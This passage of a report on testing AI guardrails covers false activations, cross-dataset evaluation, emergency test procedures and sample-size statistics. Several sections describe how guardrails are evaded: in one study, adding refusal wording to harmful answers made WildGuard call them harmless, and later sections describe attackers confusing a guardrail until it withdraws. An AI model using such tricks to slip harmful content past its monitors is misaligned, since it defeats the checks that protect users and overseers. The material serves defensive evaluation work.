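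| RoboSafe | 91.00% | 11.33% | 5.75% |

(The lowest false-alarm rate, 1.67%, came from a version of Llama Guard 3 Vision that checked the instruction and an image before the agent made a plan.)

The first row shows how often the agent fails without a guardrail, which is needed to interpret the other rows. The agent failed at about 36% of safe tasks with AgentSpec and 35% without any guardrail, so AgentSpec caused very few of the failures. RoboSafe caused most of the failures that occurred when it was used. But the agent completed slightly more tasks with RoboSafe than the 9% that RoboSafe didn't interrupt, probably because RoboSafe can make the agent correct its plan instead of stopping. The share of tasks a guardrail interrupts is therefore not the same as the share it causes to fail.

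Whether RoboSafe is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 instructions are attacks. AgentSpec would prevent about 12 harms and lose about 100 useful tasks, or 8 tasks for each harm prevented. This estimate is rough because it is based on a difference of about three tasks in 300. RoboSafe would prevent about 42 harms and lose about 5,300 tasks, or 126 for each harm prevented. That might be acceptable if the harms were as serious as house fires and the lost tasks were as minor as washing cups.

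It would be much less acceptable if some of the lost tasks were urgent, such as turning off a stove. A completion rate gives the stove and cup tasks equal weight, so a tester should report tasks where doing nothing is dangerous separately. Otherwise, the average can hide the failure, as it did with Fable 5's biology answers.

### Changing one thing at a time

A guardrail can perform well on a test because it has learned a shortcut that happens to work there. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) found that many guardrails that check a model's answers treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe. The researchers added refusal wording to harmful answers without removing any of the harmful content. WildGuard, a widely used guardrail, had caught 67% of the original answers. With the refusal wording, it changed its verdict to "harmless" on 38% of all the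 harmful answers, which would leave it catching only about 30%.

Feng and colleagues also added unrelated sentences to the same answers as a control. This changed less than 1% of WildGuard's verdicts, so the failure was caused by the refusal wording rather than by adding text in general.

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". Nothing in these examples trains a guardrail to recognize that an answer can contain both a refusal and something dangerous. Two guardrails trained on a wider range of safe answers were hardly more sensitive to refusal wording than to unrelated text. A test set built in the same way as WildGuard's training set would not reveal the problem.

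Suppressing a small number of components inside the guardrails partly fixed the problem. Across seven guardrails, the average share of harmful answers missed because of refusal wording fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guardrails could still recognise genuine refusals.

These are missed activations, but they matter to anyone trying to reduce false ones, because retraining a guardrail to allow many harmless requests it had refused may teach it this same shortcut. After loosening a guardrail, the developer should therefore test it on dangerous cases that resemble the harmless ones it has learned to allow.

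### One guardrail in two settings

The same caution applies when an operator uses a guardrail for a new purpose. In the *What Can Be Enforced?* results described in the first section, Llama Guard 3 missed about three times as large a share of violations in AgentDojo as in a curated set, but its rates of wrongful blocks were almost the same. The guardrail was therefore worse at separating dangerous from harmless cases in AgentDojo, not just set to a stricter threshold in one setting. But the study's AgentDojo set contains only 35 injected instructions, so its 46% miss rate there could easily be 17 points too high or too low.

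Testing on data from another source can reveal this problem before deployment. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* trained one guardrail design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 had an F1 score of 88.0 on that dataset and 70.4 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 there, so most of the drop came from the difference between the training and test data, not from ToxicChat being somewhat harder.

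A developer should keep at least one whole dataset out of training, as CorrectGuard did. This tests the guardrail only on changes that someone has already put into a dataset. Emergencies are rare in such datasets, so testers have to create emergency test cases.

### A procedure for testing beyond the envelope

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and a guardrail checks every command before it runs. A thorough test for harmful activation has six parts.

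| Step | Example for the server guardrail |
|---|---|
| State the design envelope | Routine maintenance, commands in English, up to 200 commands a minute, about 1 harmful command in 10,000 |
| Build cases beyond it | A live break-in, a flooded data centre, commands with comments in another language |
| Inject faults | A classifier that does not reply, an outdated list of machines, a missing log |
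| Compare outcomes with and without the safeguard | The same simulated break-in, run both ways |
| Test withdrawal and recovery | Conditions that get worse until the guardrail should step back, then return to normal |
| Load the fallback | Hundreds of requests for human approval in an hour |

The company should write down the conditions the safeguard is designed for before testing it, because afterwards it will be tempted to redefine them to exclude the failures. The description should include the share of commands that are harmful and who is available to review doubtful ones.

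The most useful test cases outside a safeguard's design conditions are those in which correct behaviour looks dangerous. During a computer break-in, a good administrator may cancel every employee's password, disconnect machines and delete accounts, which on any other day would look like sabotage. People who handle emergencies can suggest such cases better than the developers can. Testers should choose cases by how much harm a wrong block would do as well as by how likely the case is. It helps to change one condition at a time at first, to find which one causes a failure, and then to combine several, because real emergencies do.

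Testers should inject the cause of a fault and let its effects follow, which Boeing did not do in its original simulator test of MCAS. For the server guardrail, testers would disconnect the classifier, delay its replies by 30 seconds or make it return an empty answer. They would then check that the rest of the system does not treat the missing verdict as approval, as a badly written code scanner can do.

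A test of withdrawal should check whether the guardrail keeps its authority after its verdicts become unreliable, and whether it gives up its authority while they are still good. An attacker may try to cause the second error, so testers should deliberately try to confuse the guardrail until it withdraws, and see what gets through. Once conditions return to normal, the guardrail should resume without switching on and off every few seconds. The right moment to resume depends on the system. The braking standard requires the braking system to return to its normal mode almost every time the driver starts the car, whereas MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.

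Finally, the company should test the fallback under the load an emergency would create, with the people who would be on duty, including at night. If five reviewers take three minutes per command, they can handle 100 commands an hour. If a break-in produces 300 an hour, 400 will be waiting after two hours, and the newest will wait another four hours.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the safeguard

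Running a safeguard silently and recording what it would have blocked is an easy and safe way to count its mistakes, but it cannot show what happens after a block. A blocked agent may give up, try a safe alternative or find a worse way to do the same thing. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that two systems can look identical when nothing is blocked, and have guardrails with identical error rates, yet behave differently once blocking begins. In its example, one system stops safely after a block and the other attempts a new violation.

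The same study ran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a guardrail. With the stricter of two guardrails, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guardrail was off and 5 only when it was on. With the milder one, the figures were 29 and 22. A tester who compared only totals would see a net reduction of 7 attacks with the milder guardrail and miss the 22 that succeeded only when it was on. Some of the differences in outcome may be chance variation between runs, which a tester could estimate by running the agent a second time without the guardrail.

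In a separate run of 949 episodes, the stricter guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. However, it intervened in 78% of cases, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 25% to 18%. The study recommends that developers publish the error rates at the threshold they use, state whether the agent can tell that the guardrail has blocked it, and describe the data behind any guarantee.

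Once testers know the outcome of each case with and without the safeguard, they can weigh the harms. Suppose they test a safeguard in 1,000 simulated emergencies and get these results.

| | Cases | Harm in each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms prevented | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Harms caused | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |

The safeguard caused a net harm of 700 units, although it did no damage in 94% of the emergencies. If the two counts vary by chance as rare events usually do, the 95% range for the net harm is roughly 170 to 1,230. Most of this uncertainty comes from the five prevented harms, because each one changes the result as much as five of the smaller harms. Simulating more cases in which the danger is real would make the estimate more precise.

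Despite this result, the company should keep the safeguard and change what it does in an emergency. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary situations it also prevents 5 harms of 100 units each and causes 60 harms of 1 unit each, for a net benefit of 440 units. Overall, the safeguard then does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 39% of situations are emergencies, and in most systems far fewer are. If a better fallback reduced the harm of each false activation in an emergency from 20 units to 8, the total harm caused would fall to 480 units, and the safeguard would do slightly more good than harm even in emergencies, without any improvement in its accuracy.

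### How many trials are enough

A test with no false activations does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r.

To support the claim that a safeguard activates falsely at most once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a false activation. If one occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. At that rate, a service that makes a million decisions a day would still have up to 100 false activations daily.

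Published tests are usually much smaller. No false activations on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts would only show that the rate on such prompts is below about 1.2%. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests guardrails on robot instructions, notes that when a guardrail flags none of 51 instructions, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. (It uses a slightly stricter calculation than the one above, which gives about 6%.)

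The trials must also be representative and independent. If a tester has a language model rewrite each of 100 prompts 300 times, the 30,000 rewrites may provide little more information than the original 100 prompts, because a guardrail that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of its rewrites correctly too.

A large test of ordinary traffic can also miss emergencies. If 1 request in 100,000 comes from an emergency, a sample of 30,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none, so a guardrail that wrongly blocked every emergency request would usually get a perfect score. Testers therefore have to simulate emergencies separately. About 300 independent simulations of one kind of emergency without a false activation would support a false-activation rate below 1% for that kind, but not for any other.

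Test results also become outdated when the system changes. Some guardrails are probes that monitor a model's internal activity, so updating the model can alter their error rates even if the guardrail itself is unchanged. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares the false-activation rate on the same harmless examples before and after an update, and counts the guardrail as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A drop in false activations can mean that the guardrail has stopped reacting to real danger, so the tester should rerun the dangerous examples as well.
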